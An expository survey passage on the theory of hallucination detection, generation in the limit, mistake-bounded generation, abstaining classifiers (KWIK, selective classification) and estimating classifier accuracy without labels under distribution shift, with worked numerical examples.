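This possibility result depends on every true negation eventually appearing in the data. Ordinary text contains few denials of things that nobody has claimed, so nested candidates may still describe a training corpus better. But true statements can contain a good deal of information about errors, and the amount depends on what people deny.

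### Labelled false statements

In Karbasi and colleagues' positive theorem, the adversary lists every statement, true or false, with a correct label. Every countable class then has a detector. The detector answers "clean" until it receives a statement that is labeled "false" and that the model can output, and it answers "hallucinating" from then on. It never switches if the model is clean, because no such statement exists, and it eventually switches otherwise, because the list includes every false statement the model can output.

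This detector finds an error only after somebody has labelled that exact statement as false. It doesn't use the true examples or the class, so the theorem holds even if the class is uncountable. A verdict of "hallucinating" is always certain because it is based on a labelled error, but a verdict of "clean" is uncertain as long as any of the model's outputs are unlabelled.

Karbasi and colleagues see the result as theoretical support for methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's outputs guide its training. This support is rather weak, because the theorem does not guarantee that a detector can learn from rated statements how to judge unrated ones. A practical detector has to do so, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ sequences of ten words and people can rate only a minute fraction of them.

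A detector that does generalise exists in the same setting. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that Gold showed every countable class to be identifiable from labelled examples. The learner names the lowest-numbered candidate that agrees with all the labels so far. A label eventually contradicts each wrong candidate before *K*, so the learner ends up at *K*. We can build a detector from this learner as described above.

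Suppose, in the class of multiples, that the truth is the even numbers and the model can output all even numbers and 1,001. Once the learner has the labels for 1 (false) and 2 (true), its hypothesis is the multiples of 2. A detector that relies on this hypothesis can flag 1,001 as soon as it inspects it, whereas the look-up detector must wait for its label. However, the hypothesis may be wrong at first, so the generalising detector can raise false alarms. It also fails if the truth lies outside the class.

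Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs. One is enough for some classes, such as the class of the full set and the sets {1, …, *n*}. The detector can assume that the truth is the full set, which has no false examples, until it sees one. That example shows that the truth is one of the finite sets, and true examples are then enough to identify it.

Wrong labels are more damaging. Consider a class with two members, the full set and the set of all numbers except 5, and suppose that one label in the list may be wrong. A list that marks every number as true could be a correct list for the full set, or a list for the other set with a mistake at 5. A model that outputs every number hallucinates only in the second case, but the detector can't tell the cases apart because it receives the same data in both. With error-free data, even true examples alone are enough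 to identify this class.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, study a weaker signal. Their learner receives pairs of statements in which exactly one is true, but isn't told which. They ask when a learner can identify or generate the truth from such pairs. They do not study detection, but we can turn any learner that identifies *K* into a detector, whatever data it uses, so their positive results on identification also give detectors.

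If the class consists of the one-gap sets, the learner can tell from the pairs {7, 3} and {7, 12} that 7 is the gap, because every pair must contain the false number. If some pairs are corrupt, the learner can choose the number that is absent from the fewest pairs. Li and colleagues show that this works for any finite number of corrupt pairs, even if the learner doesn't know how many there are. With ordinary true examples, allowing even one error makes the same class impossible to learn, because a list of all natural numbers then fits every candidate.

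Pairs can also be worse than true examples. If the truth is either the even numbers or the odd numbers, one true example shows which, but the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on fit both candidates. If the number of corrupt pairs may keep growing, however slowly, then for any two candidates, some list of pairs fits both.

### Generating true statements without knowing it

Generating true statements can be easier than detecting whether a model hallucinates. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced *generation in the limit*, in which the learner receives true examples as before and, after each one, must output a statement that has not yet appeared. The learner succeeds if all its outputs are true from some point on. They proved that every countable class of infinite sets has a learner that succeeds.

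The full set and the one-gap sets form one such class, which has no detector. The learner can output the second-smallest number that hasn't appeared. After 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, it skips 4 and outputs 7. If 7 is the gap, that output is an error, but once 1 to 6 have all appeared, 7 remains the smallest missing number and the learner never outputs it again.

The general method is similarly cautious. At step *t*, the learner considers the first *t* candidates and drops those that the examples contradict. A remaining candidate qualifies if it lies inside every remaining candidate with a lower number. The learner outputs an unseen member of the highest-numbered candidate that qualifies. Eventually every remaining candidate numbered below *K* contains *K*, so *K* qualifies. Any qualifying candidate with a higher number lies inside *K*, so the output is true whether the learner uses *K* or one of those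 candidates.

These learners build their own *G*, so they know how they chose their outputs. The impossibility theorem rules out a detector that works for every possible *G*, including the output of models that someone else built in an unknown way, so it does not always prevent a learner from monitoring itself. Suppose that the truth is either the full set or the full set without one odd number. This class has no detector, because the full set again lacks a tell-tale. But a learner that outputs only even numbers can be certain, before seeing any examples, that it never hallucinates.

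That knowledge isn't always useful. If the learner outputs every number regardless of the examples, knowing this doesn't help identify which numbers are false, and the impossibility proof applies unchanged.

Any learner that generates in the limit has a trivial self-monitor that always reports the current output as true. The report is correct from some point on, but it is useless because the monitor gives the same report during all the earlier errors. Success in the limit is too weak a requirement for a monitor because a user would rather know when the errors are over.

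*Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) studies generators that output an infinite set of statements at each step. Generation is *stable* if this set is eventually correct and stops changing. It is *certifiable* if the generator can always eventually guarantee that its current set is true under every candidate that fits the examples. The paper proves that certifiable generation is possible exactly when every candidate *K* has a finite subset *T* such that the candidates containing *T* share infinitely many members. Once all of *T* has appeared in the examples, the generator can safely output those shared members.

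In the class of multiples, one example is enough for a learner to generate without error. If the example is 12, the true language must be the multiples of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12, and all six contain the multiples of 12. The learner therefore knows that any multiple of 12 is a correct output, even if it never learns which of the six is the true language.

For the one-gap sets, generation is stable but not certifiable. The learner outputs every number except the smallest one that has not appeared, and this output is correct and stops changing once every number below the gap has appeared. But any number that hasn't appeared might be the gap, so the sets that fit the examples have only those examples in common, and the learner can never certify a new number. If we add the full set to the class, even stable generation becomes impossible.

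Mansouri and colleagues also consider a learner that can ask, at each step, whether a statement of its choice is true. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2025) shows that unlimited such questions make generation possible for some classes where it otherwise isn't. For the one-gap sets, the learner can ask about 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds the gap, and then certify every number except the gap.

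However, such questions don't always make the learner certain. Suppose the truth is either the even numbers, or the even numbers up to some point and the odd numbers after it. If the truth is the even numbers, finitely many examples and answers always leave open a switch to odd numbers further on, so the learner can never certify an infinite set of outputs. It can still identify the truth in the limit. It guesses the even numbers until an odd number appears. After that, it guesses the even numbers up to the largest even example so far and the odd numbers from the smallest odd example onwards. Mansouri and colleagues prove in general that classes of this kind exist.

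### How many errors a generator makes

A generator that can't tell when its errors are over may still be able to limit their number. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) points out that the last error can come very late even if there are few errors in total. Suppose that two candidates share exactly a million statements, and that the adversary presents these first. The generator can output these too until they run out, but then it has to guess, and the adversary can make the guess wrong by continuing with the other candidate. The generator's only error then comes at step 1,000,001.

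For a class of *N* candidates, Kleinberg and colleagues give a method that makes at most log₂ *N* errors. Each candidate starts with a weight of 1. At each step, the generator scores every statement that has not appeared by the total weight of the candidates that contain it, and outputs a statement with the highest score. Then a new true example arrives, and the weights are updated. Candidates that lack the example drop to a weight of 0, those that contain it but not the generator's output double in weight, and the rest stay the same.

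To see why this works, let *a* be the total weight of the candidates that contain both the output and the example, *b* the weight of those that contain only the output, *c* the weight of those that contain only the example, and *d* the weight of the rest. The total changes from *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* to *a* + 2*c*. The generator could have output the example itself but preferred a statement with at least as much weight, so *a* + *b* ≥ *a* + *c*, and therefore *c* ≤ *b*. It follows that

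*a* + 2*c* ≤ *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*,

so the total never rises above its starting value, *N*. Every error doubles the weight of *K*, which starts at 1. After *M* errors this weight is 2 to the power *M*, which cannot exceed *N*.

With 1,000 candidates, the generator makes at most nine errors, however long it runs. After a million outputs, it can guarantee that at least 999,991 were true, although nobody has checked any of them and it may be unable to identify the false ones. This guarantee requires the truth to be among the candidates and a new true example at every step. Those examples are external feedback, even though they are not verdicts on the generator's own outputs.

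For finite classes, Kleinberg and colleagues show that the same method also makes its last error by the earliest possible deadline. For infinite classes, their limit on the number of errors depends on *K*'s position in the numbering. If candidate *i* starts with weight 1/*i*² and the generator considers 2*ᵗ* candidates at step *t*, their formula gives at most 29 errors when *K* is the thousandth candidate and at most 59 when it is the millionth. The generator has no access to this position, so it cannot use the formula to compute a definite limit on its own errors.

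The infinite case also involves a trade-off between making few errors and making the last one early. Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju had earlier given deadlines for the last error, and any algorithm that meets those deadlines must sometimes make a number of errors proportional to the position of *K*. The weighting method makes far fewer errors, but its last one may come later.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allow infinitely many errors and restrict only their long-run share of the steps. A generator that errs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on makes infinitely many errors, but their share falls towards zero. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that for some classes a generator can achieve a long-run error share of zero but cannot make only finitely many errors. For every error rate above zero, they also construct a class for which that rate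 is the lowest achievable. In the worst case, the adversary can prevent the generator from ever producing a true new statement.

All these classes are uncountable, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method makes only finitely many errors on countable ones. Computer programs can be numbered, so a class is countable if each candidate truth in it has a program that checks it. The hierarchy of rates may therefore matter little for language models.

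A generator with a low rate of false outputs can still make many different false statements. If it outputs each true statement 99 times and then one new false statement, only 1% of its outputs are false, but half of its distinct statements are. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also study generators that are not allowed to repeat themselves, and find the same kind of hierarchy.

A generator can avoid errors by leaving out much of what is true, as the learner that outputs only even numbers does. Panigrahi and colleagues recall that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original method could cover a share of the truth that shrinks toward zero. A later method by Kleinberg and Fan Wei covers at least half of the truth for every countable class. No method can guarantee more, because the adversary's examples may use up the other half.

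## Classifiers that answer only when certain

A classifier can also avoid errors by *abstaining*, which means declining to answer. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, call a learner *reliable* if it produces a program that returns "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and whose "yes" and "no" are always right. A program that always returns "I don't know" meets this requirement, so they also require the program to be *useful*, meaning that with high probability it returns "I don't know" on only a small share of inputs. The share of inputs it does answer is its *coverage*.

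One example is the tax rule for who counts as a dependant. A reliable program might give no answer for an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening ancestors are all dead, but it would never misclassify her. This requirement is stricter than success in the limit, which allows any number of early errors.

### Answering where the remaining hypotheses agree

The learner keeps every hypothesis that agrees with all the labelled examples, a set known as the *version space*. It answers a new input only if all these hypotheses give the same answer, and otherwise abstains. If the problem is realizable and the labels are right, the true rule is always in the version space, so a unanimous answer is always correct.

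Under the redness rule, a learner that has seen a dog at 0.3 and a fox at 0.6 abstains only between those two values, where the thresholds that fit both examples disagree. If it has *n* labelled photographs with redness spread evenly from 0 to 1, the nearest example on each side of the true threshold is about 1/*n* away on average, so the expected gap is about 2/*n*. With 1,000 photographs, the learner would abstain on about two in every thousand new ones and classify the rest correctly, without anyone checking its answers.

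A monitor for a classifier that always answers can flag every answer in this gap, since any of them could be wrong. The monitor catches all the errors if the classifier's own threshold is also in the gap. But if redness is evenly spread, and the classifier's threshold is 0.45 while the true one is 0.5, five in six of the flags are false alarms.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, use a two-world argument to prove that no method can answer more often than this one and still guarantee that it never errs. A method that answers "fox" at 0.45 after those two labels would be wrong if the threshold were 0.5, and the labels would be the same in that case. They also point out that the usual practical approach, abstaining when a confidence score is low, does not produce this optimal rule.

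A version space can be infinite, but the learner doesn't always have to list it. For linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, El-Yaniv and Wiener test each label separately by adding the new input to the training data with that label and checking whether a line can still separate the classes. If both labels pass, the learner abstains. If only one passes, the learner outputs that label.

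### How often the learner has to abstain

For a class of *N* hypotheses and *m* random labelled examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener guarantee, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, a coverage of at least

1 − (*N* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / *m*.

The proof starts with any set of hypotheses that disagree with each other on at least a share *ε* of inputs. They can all remain in the version space only if no training example falls where they disagree, and the probability of that is at most (1 − *ε*)*ᵐ*. There are 2*ᴺ* sets of hypotheses, so the probability that any such set remains is at most 2*ᴺ*(1 − *ε*)*ᵐ* ≤ 2*ᴺ* exp(−*εm*). Setting the last bound equal to *δ* and solving for *ε* gives the formula.

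With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the learner abstains on at most 7% of inputs. If it instead picked any hypothesis that fits the data and always answered, the standard bound on its error, (ln *N* + ln(1/*δ*))/*m*, would be 0.1%. The abstention bound is larger because it depends on *N* itself rather than ln *N*.

Some classes do force the learner to abstain this often. Suppose that at most one of a million animals carries an infection, and that it could be any of them. After 1,000 negative tests, each of the other 999,000 animals might still be the carrier, so the learner has to abstain on all of them. A learner that always answers "healthy" makes at most one error in a million, but we can't certify its answer for any single untested animal. El-Yaniv and Wiener use a similar class, in which exactly one item differs from the rest, to show that their formula is the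 best possible up to a constant factor.

Infinite hypothesis classes can be even worse. In another of their examples, the hypotheses are straight lines in the plane, and the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, one for each label. However many points on an arc the learner has seen, a line can still separate any new point from the rest, so the learner abstains on practically every new input. But with the same hypotheses and inputs drawn from a finite mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters, the guaranteed coverage approaches 100% as the data grow.

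Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, gives a bound that holds for every distribution and depends on the *star number*, which he had introduced with Yang. The star number is the size *s* of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a hypothesis *h*₀ and, for each input in the set, another hypothesis that differs from *h*₀ on that input but on no other input in the set. If there are such sets of every size, the star number is infinite.

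Thresholds have a star number of 2. Starting from a threshold of 0.5, we can change the label at 0.3 alone by moving the threshold to 0.2, or the label at 0.6 alone by moving it to 0.7. We can't change a third label at 0.8 alone, because moving the threshold past 0.8 would also change the label at 0.6. The infection class has a star number of one million, and the star number of straight lines in the plane is infinite.

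Hanneke's result is that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the hypotheses in the version space disagree on at most a constant times

(*s* + ln(1/*δ*)) / *m*

of the inputs, whatever their distribution. Abstentions therefore become rare once the number of examples is much larger than the star number. If the star number is infinite, no number of examples guarantees any coverage for every distribution. One can always choose a far larger set of inputs whose labels can change one at a time, make them equally likely and let *h*₀ be the truth. The learner then has to abstain on every input in the set that it hasn't seen.

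An infinite star number does much less harm to a learner that always answers. Hanneke considers classes with a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is 1 for both the thresholds and the infection class. If the star number is finite, the error of every learner that fits its data has a bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*. If it is infinite, the best such bound shrinks only slightly more slowly, in proportion to (log *m*)/*m*.

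### Learning what it doesn't know

These learners receive all their labels before they have to answer. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, study a learner that has to do both at once. In their KWIK model, named after the title, an adversary picks the true rule from the class and presents inputs one at a time, in any order. The learner either answers or returns "I don't know", and it receives the correct label only in the second case. A single wrong answer counts as failure of the whole run, and the number of "I don't know"s must stay below a fixed bound. (For numerical answers, the model allows a small inaccuracy and a small probability of failure.)

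Li and colleagues had in mind programs that explore, such as one that looks for the lowest-cost route through a network. Suppose that the cost of each road is a weighted sum of three known features, with unknown weights. If a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1, a road with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 2, even if the program has never used it. The cost of a road with features (0, 0, 1) can't be determined from these two roads. A program that picks any weights that fit, such as 1, 1 and 1, may take the second-best route forever, since nothing leads it to try another. A KWIK learner abstains when a road's cost is undetermined, so the program can try that road. With *d* features, the learner abstains at most *d* times.

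Given a finite class of *N* hypotheses, a learner that answers only when all remaining hypotheses agree abstains at most *N* − 1 times, because the label it receives after each abstention eliminates at least one hypothesis. In an example from the paper, one regular at a bar always starts a fight unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. Ten regulars make 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner can predict fights after at most 89 abstentions, although 1,024 groups could turn up. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, notes that abstaining here amounts to requesting a label, and that the same algorithm arose independently in research on learners that choose which examples to have labelled.

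The number of abstentions depends heavily on the order of the inputs. Suppose there are a million possible redness thresholds and the adversary presents animals from least to most red, all of them dogs. Each label rules out only one threshold, so the learner may have to abstain 999,999 times. On random photographs, a learner with the same class of thresholds had to abstain very few times.

Avoiding all errors can also require exponentially more abstentions than the number of errors a learner would otherwise make. Suppose an animal is a fox exactly if it has all the traits on an unknown list, drawn from 20 yes-or-no traits. A learner that may err can begin by requiring all 20 traits and answering "not a fox" whenever a required trait is missing. It errs only on foxes, and after each error it can drop the required traits that the fox lacked, so it makes at most 20 errors.

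Now suppose the adversary presents every possible animal with exactly ten of the traits, and none is a fox. For each animal, a rule that requires exactly its ten traits would make it the only fox among them. The learner therefore can't infer any animal's label from the labels of the others, and if it must not err, it has to abstain on all 184,756. Li and colleagues also allow rules that require some traits to be absent. With *n* traits, they report that a learner that may err can keep its errors to at most *n* + 1, while a KWIK learner may have to abstain a number of times that grows at least as fast as 2 to the power *n*/2.

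Allowing even one error greatly reduces the number of abstentions needed. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, let the learner make up to *k* errors and show it the label after every round. They prove that (*k* + 1)*N*^(1/(*k* + 1)) abstentions are enough for *N* hypotheses. For a million hypotheses, this is 2,000 abstentions if one error is allowed and 300 if two are, compared with 999,999 if none are.

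With one error allowed, the learner counts how many remaining hypotheses give each answer. If the minority has at least 1,000 members, the learner abstains, and the label then rules out at least 1,000 hypotheses, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. Otherwise the learner follows the majority. If the majority is wrong, fewer than 1,000 hypotheses remain, and the learner can then answer only when they all agree, abstaining fewer than 1,000 more times. But until it has made its error, it can't certify any answer on which the remaining hypotheses disagree.

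### Certainty about a false answer

All these guarantees fail if the true rule lies outside the class. Suppose that in the survey's forest, animals with a redness between 0.5 and 0.85 are foxes, and anything redder is an Irish setter, a dog with a very red coat. After the labels at 0.3 and 0.6, the learner certifies a setter at 0.9 as a fox, because every remaining threshold classifies it as one. The learner's data and version space are the same as they would be if the redness rule were true.

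A wrong label can have the same effect. Suppose the true threshold is 0.5 and the ranger mistakenly labels a dog at 0.4 as a fox. Together with the dog at 0.3, this label leaves only thresholds between 0.3 and 0.4, so the learner certifies every dog between 0.4 and 0.5 as a fox. A true threshold of 0.35 would have produced the same labels without any mistake.

More labels may expose the problem. If the ranger correctly labels a dog at 0.45, no threshold fits all the data and the version space is empty. This shows that something is wrong, but not whether the fault is in a label or the redness rule. In the KWIK model, however, the learner never receives this label, because it receives labels only when it abstains, and it doesn't abstain at 0.45, where all its hypotheses agree. Li and colleagues require the limit on abstentions to hold even when the truth is outside the class, and accept that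 the answers may then be wrong. Because of this limit, the learner eventually stops receiving labels whether or not it has found the truth.

### Noisy labels

If any label may be wrong, a learner can no longer discard a hypothesis because of one contradiction, but it can still average over many labels. For example, a KWIK learner that has to estimate a biased coin's chance of heads to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, can abstain for 185 flips and then report the share of heads. After that it never needs to abstain from giving this estimate, but it still can't predict the next flip with certainty.

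In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove a weaker guarantee for classification that doesn't require the truth to be in the class. Under certain conditions on the class and the data, a learner can match the best hypothesis in the class on every input it answers, while abstaining on a smaller share of inputs as the data grow. But the best hypothesis may itself be wrong. If the best threshold classifies setters as foxes, the learner may do so too. The method is also hard to compute, because it has to find the hypothesis with the fewest errors on noisy data.

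Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data*, consider data in which the labels of some inputs are nearly random, as they might be for photographs taken in thick fog. They train an ordinary classifier, then train a selector to accept inputs where the classifier agrees with the label and reject the rest. With enough data, the selector identifies nearly all the informative inputs, even if most of the training labels are random. The result assumes that informative and uninformative inputs differ clearly in label noise, and that the true rule and the ideal selector belong to known classes.

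### Hostile inputs

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting between random inputs and the fully adversarial sequences of KWIK. Inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, but an adversary may insert any number of its own. The learner sees the correct label after every round but is never told which inputs the adversary inserted. Its total error counts every wrong answer and every abstention on a random input, but not abstentions on inserted inputs.

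Thresholds show how this helps. Suppose the learner knows the distribution of the random inputs and faces a million rounds. It measures the gap between its reddest known dog and its least red known fox by the chance that a random input falls inside. While this chance is above one in a million, the learner gives whichever answer would leave the larger gap if correct. A wrong answer therefore at least halves the gap, so 20 errors are enough to bring the chance below one in a million. From then on, the learner abstains inside the gap, and on average it abstains this way on at most one random input over the whole run. The adversary can keep inserting inputs into the gap, but this no longer adds to the learner's error.

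For any class of VC dimension *d*, Goel and colleagues achieve a total error of order *d*² log *T* over *T* rounds if the learner knows the distribution. If it doesn't, their bound for classes of VC dimension 1 is of order √(*T* log *T*). For a million rounds and VC dimension 1, ignoring constants, the bounds are about 14 with a known distribution and 3,700 with an unknown one. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, extend the results for an unknown distribution to every class of finite VC dimension. Their learner's error per round falls towards zero if the adversary doesn't react to the learner's answers. Against an adversary that does react, they prove similar guarantees for some structured classes, including linear classifiers. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) cites a lower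 bound of order √*T* for VC dimension 1 and extends it to higher dimensions, so an unknown distribution does make the problem much harder.

All of these results require the true rule to be in the class. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, corrects some inaccuracies in the arguments of Goel and colleagues and extends the approach to thresholds with randomly flipped labels. She also points out that the learner can't compute its own total error, because the labels show which of its answers were wrong but not which of its abstentions count as errors.

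### When labels arrive only sometimes

*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that receives a label only when it abstains, as in KWIK, but allows for the possibility that no classifier in the class matches the true labels. One application is a smart speaker that handles easy requests itself and sends hard ones to a larger, more accurate model over the internet. The speaker gets the right answer only for the requests it sends.

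The hypotheses in this setting may abstain, and the class includes one that always does. No label can contradict that hypothesis, so the remaining hypotheses never agree unanimously on an answer. The learner therefore runs spot checks by abstaining at random on a small share *p* of the inputs it could answer. If *p* is 1%, a hypothesis that classifies setters as foxes has a 1% chance of being exposed each time it errs, so on average the learner discards it after about 100 errors. Unlike a KWIK learner, this one keeps checking answers it could have given with confidence.

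Gangrade and colleagues compare the learner with the hypothesis that, in hindsight, makes no errors and abstains least. Over *T* rounds, the learner can keep its errors to about *T*^*μ* and its extra abstentions to about *T*^(1 − *μ*), for any *μ* between 0 and 1. Ignoring the size of the hypothesis class and logarithmic factors, a million rounds would allow 1,000 errors with 1,000 extra abstentions, or 100 errors with 10,000 extra abstentions. Gangrade and colleagues also prove that no learner can improve on this trade-off in general.

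*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) covers the reverse case, in which the label arrives only if the learner answers. For example, if a survey withholds an uncertain identification, its organizers may never learn whether it was correct. The paper assigns a fixed loss to each abstention and compares the learner's total loss with that of the best rule in a class, without assuming that any rule in the class is always right. If labels arrived every round and the loss for an error were infinite, the problem would become KWIK.

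## Estimating accuracy and calibration without labels

A learner that abstains can avoid errors, but most classifiers answer every time. Suppose the survey moves its cameras to a new forest, where the classifier labels 1,000 photographs and no ranger checks them. The organizers want to know what share of the labels is wrong. They know the classifier's error rate in the old forest, but the new forest may be different. A difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on is called a *distribution shift*.

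### Assumptions about the shift

Garg and colleagues consider an estimator that is given the exact frequency of every combination of input and label in the old data, and of every input in the new data. It lacks only the new *labelling rule*, which gives the chance of each label for a given input. They prove that the information given determines every classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave just one possible labelling rule.

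One half of the proof is easy because, if only one rule is possible, we can calculate any classifier's error rate. For the other half, suppose that two rules remain possible and that they disagree on some inputs that occur in the new forest. Consider a classifier that answers "dog" wherever the first rule gives foxes a higher chance than the second rule does, and "fox" wherever it gives them a lower chance. On each of these inputs, the classifier is more likely to be wrong under the first rule, so its error rate differs between the two rules, but the estimator has the same data in both cases.

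The proposition concerns arbitrary classifiers, but a particular classifier may be easier to assess. Suppose half of the new photographs come from dawn and half from dusk. Under one rule, 90% of the animals at dawn and 60% of those at dusk are foxes, and under the other these figures are swapped. A classifier that answers "fox" at dawn and "dog" at dusk errs on 35% of the photographs under the first rule and 65% under the second. But a classifier that always answers "fox" errs on 25% under both, so we know its accuracy without knowing which rule is true.

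Each of two common assumptions leaves only one possible rule. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but the chance that a given input is a fox does not, and the old data includes every kind of input found in the new data. The survey can then estimate the new error rate from its old labelled photographs by giving more weight to the kinds that have become more common. Under *label shift*, the share of foxes changes, but foxes and dogs each look as they did before. The survey then weights the photographs by species.

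Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method works for every kind of shift, because the correct answer for the same data can depend on the assumptions. Suppose half of the animals in the old forest were foxes, and 90% of the foxes but 30% of the dogs were red. The classifier calls red animals foxes and the rest dogs, so its error rate was 20%. In the new forest, 78% of the animals are red, up from 60%.

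Under label shift, foxes must now make up 80% of the animals, since 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The classifier still gets 10% of foxes and 30% of dogs wrong, which gives an error rate of 14%. Under covariate shift, a red animal is still a dog one time in four and a pale animal is still a fox one time in eight, so the error rate is

0.78 × 0.25 + 0.22 × 0.125 ≈ 0.22.

The classifier has either improved or become worse, and the unlabelled photographs can't show which.

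Garg and colleagues give an example with two bell curves, one for each label, in which the two assumptions give different error rates for some classifiers. They state that the rates differ for every classifier, but this is wrong and relies on a sign error in the proof. The rates are equal if both labels were equally common in the old data and the classifier draws its line midway between the curves. Their conclusion still holds because it needs only one classifier for which the rates differ, such as one that always gives the same answer.

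Methods that work well in practice also depend on assumptions about the shift, stated or not. Garg and colleagues' own method counts every answer below a confidence threshold as an error. Some of those answers are right, and some errors lie above the threshold, so the count is correct only if these two groups are the same size.

They prove that the balance holds under one simple kind of shift. For example, a classifier might rely partly on the animal and partly on the background, which usually fits the species but sometimes misleads. Such a classifier might err only on photographs with a misleading background. If the new forest has more of these photographs but is otherwise the same, the right answers below the threshold and the errors above it increase in the same proportion, and the estimate stays correct. If the animals that are easiest to recognise also disappear, the errors can increase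 more than the low-confidence answers do, and the method then overestimates accuracy.

Their experiments show a similar pattern. On new versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best variant of the method was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. They also used four collections in which some of the new photographs showed subgroups missing from the training data, as when a dog classifier is tested on a breed it wasn't trained on. The average error was 7 to 18 points for these subgroups, compared with 4 to 10 points for familiar ones. The method still did better than its competitors, but an estimate that is off by 18 points would be of little use to the survey.

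### Accuracy from agreement

If the survey has several classifiers, it can make assumptions about how they err instead of how the forest has changed. Suppose it has three, and write each answer and each true label as +1 for a fox and −1 for a dog. The product of an answer and the true label is +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. For a classifier with accuracy *p*, this product averages

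*a* = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1,

which is 0 for coin tossing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

The survey can't calculate *a* directly without the true labels, but it can multiply two classifiers' answers on each photograph and average the products over all photographs. Each product equals the product of the two classifiers' answer-times-label terms, because the label appears twice in the latter and its square is always 1. If foxes and dogs are equally common, each classifier is equally accurate on both, and the errors are independent given the label, then the average product of the first two classifiers' answers is *a*₁*a*₂. Independence means that among photographs of foxes, for example, an error by one classifier doesn't change the chance that another errs.

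If the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the values of *a* are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The expected products are 0.48 for the first and second classifiers, 0.32 for the first and third, and 0.24 for the second and third. (These correspond to agreement on 74%, 66% and 62% of the photographs.) To recover the accuracies from the products, we calculate

*a*₁² = (*a*₁*a*₂)(*a*₁*a*₃) / (*a*₂*a*₃) = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

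So *a*₁ is 0.8 and the first classifier's accuracy is 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4, so the other two accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7.

Two classifiers would not be enough, because a product of 0.48 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 but also 1 and 0.74. Even with three, *a*₁ could be −0.8 instead of 0.8, and the accuracies would then be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. This would happen if every true label were the opposite of what we thought. To exclude this case, we have to assume that the classifiers beat chance. Jaffe and colleagues assume this for more than half of them.

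Logical constraints can sometimes exclude the reversed world too. Platanios and colleagues classify phrases into categories such as bird, fish and city, where nothing can belong to two categories. If "Paris" is a city and neither a bird nor a fish, reversing all the labels would make it both a bird and a fish, which violates the constraint.

Once we have the accuracies, we can also estimate the chance that a single answer is wrong. Suppose the first classifier answers "fox" and the other two answer "dog". Under the same assumptions, the chance of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 for a fox and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 for a dog. The chance that the first classifier is wrong is therefore about 51%, even though it is the most accurate of the three. If all three answer "fox", the chance that they are wrong is only about 1%.

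Jaffe and colleagues' method needs fewer assumptions than this example. To allow for a classifier that recognises foxes better than dogs, they replace the average product with the covariance, which subtracts the product of the two classifiers' average answers. If the proportion of foxes is unknown, they estimate it from the answers of three classifiers at a time, which requires the errors within each group of three to be independent. The estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* unlabelled photographs, so four times as many photographs halve it. With more than two species, the method still recovers how often a classifier recognises each one, but generally not which wrong species it names when it fails.

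### When classifiers share their errors

The independence assumption is hard to satisfy, since classifiers trained on similar photographs tend to misclassify the same ones. In the extreme case, the survey has three copies of one classifier with an accuracy of 0.7. They always agree, so all the products are 1 and the calculation estimates each copy's accuracy as 1.

A small overlap in errors also distorts the estimates considerably. Suppose that all three classifiers err on the same 10% of the photographs, perhaps because the animal is facing away from the camera, and have independent errors and accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on the rest. Each expected product is now 0.1 plus nine-tenths of its previous value, so the products are 0.532, 0.388 and 0.316. The calculation then gives accuracies of about 0.90, 0.83 and 0.74, but the true accuracies are 0.81, 0.72 and 0.63.

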